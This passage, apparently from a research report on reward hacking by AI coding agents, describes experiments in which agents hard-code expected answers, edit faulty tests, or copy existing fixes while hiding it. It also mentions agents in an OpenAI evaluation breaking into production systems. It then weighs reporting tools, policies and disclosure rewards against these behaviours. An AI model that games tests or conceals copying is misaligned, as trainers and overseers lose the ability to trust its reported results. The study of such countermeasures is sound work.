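Instructions also affect some models much less than others. Gomez tested eight models on nine programming problems whose tests were faulty, for example because they rejected valid solutions. With no special instructions, agents hacked in 23.6% of runs, mostly by hard-coding expected answers or editing the tests. A brief instruction in the prompt lowered the rate to 16.9%, and a longer written policy lowered it to 9.7%. But Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more often with the policy than without it.

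### Could agents earn a reward for naming their source?

Gomez also tested whether agents would report a problem instead of cheating. In some conditions, agents could call a tool that reported faulty tests to an independent authority.

| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| No policy or reporting tool | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

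Each condition had 360 runs. With both measures, agents used the tool in 26.4% of runs, and none of those runs involved hacking. Six of the eight models stopped hacking, and all remaining cases came from the two Gemini models. The agents solved about as many problems as before.

Agents rarely volunteered the information unless prompted. Across all conditions, including the one with the brief instruction, they showed some concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but only 12% of runs ended with a submitted answer that mentioned a problem. When agents used the reporting tool, they named the actual fault in 153 of 154 reports.

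Gomez's experiment is limited to nine problems and to models that hacked in at least 8% of baseline runs. The prompts also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the results combine the effect of the tool with that of the advice. The experiment also did not involve agents looking up published fixes.

Still, a reporting tool could reduce some copying. When hidden tests check for requirements the task never stated, an agent could report the problem instead of copying the fix, and the report would help the trainer repair the task.

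Trainers would have to decide how much to reward a report. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. It made the proposal after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations faced impossible tasks and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI has also used reinforcement learning to train models to give "confessions", separate reports in which they disclose misbehaviour afterwards.

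#### What a disclosed copy should earn

No published study appears to have trained agents to disclose that they found an existing fix. A simple model shows why choosing the reward would be hard. Suppose a copied fix always passes, a disclosed copy earns partial credit *c*, and a hidden copy earns 1 unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability *d*. The agent solves the task unaided with probability *s*.

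Hiding a copy earns 1 − *d* on average, so disclosing it earns more only if *c* is greater than 1 − *d*. But *c* must also be less than *s*, or the agent will do better by copying and disclosing than by doing the work itself. The numbers below are illustrations.

| Chance of catching a hidden copy (*d*) | Credit needed to make disclosure pay (*c*) | Tasks where working still pays better than disclosure |
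|---|---|---|
| 30% | More than 0.7 | Those the agent solves more than 70% of the time |
| 60% | More than 0.4 | Those it solves more than 40% of the time |
| 90% | More than 0.1 | Those it solves more than 10% of the time |

Rewarding disclosure therefore can't make up for a weak grader. If the grader catches only 30% of hidden copies, the reward needed to get agents to disclose copying is so high that they will prefer copying on most hard tasks.

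A trainer could instead keep the reward for the code unchanged and add a small, separate bonus for accurately reporting sources, so the agent would lose no reward by naming one. Copying would still be rewarded, but the reports would show which tasks leak their solutions, and the trainer could repair those tasks or drop them. The trainer could also easily check a named commit or web page against the submitted code.

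On backports and other tasks where the job is to use an existing fix, an agent that copied the fix and disclosed it could earn full credit, provided the instructions made clear which kind of task it had.

### Which methods have trainers tested?

Teams have used several of these methods in training, but usually together, so it is hard to say how much each one helps. Xiaomi compared training runs with and without its online grader. It measured pass rates and attempt length and audited code quality, but didn't report how the grader changed copying. The Qwen team's comparison is the clearest test of a penalty for lookup.

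| Method | Where teams used it | Evidence about copying |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for detected lookup (Qwen team) | Training | Attempts fell from 38% to 1% of runs, as counted by the same monitor |
| Corrected examples (Xiaomi) | Training | Better alignment, with no figures |
| Zero reward for confirmed copies (Xiaomi) | Training, with the network closed | Less than 2% of attempts confirmed as hacks |
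| Judge for passing code (Reflection AI) | Training | Can catch gamed tests, but not a clean copy from the code alone |
| Trajectory scan (Zhao and colleagues) | Evaluation, possibly training | Pilot runs without restrictions showed agents fetching fixes |
| Judge for known strategies (Poolside) | Test time | No significant hacking found in Laguna M.1 and XS.2 |
| Instruction against copying | Training at Xiaomi, test time at NVIDIA | Large falls in detected copying at test time; no separate result from training |
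| Policy and reporting tool (Gomez) | Test time | Hacking of faulty tests fell from 23.6% to 5.3%; lookup not tested |
| Reward for naming a source | Apparently untested | None |
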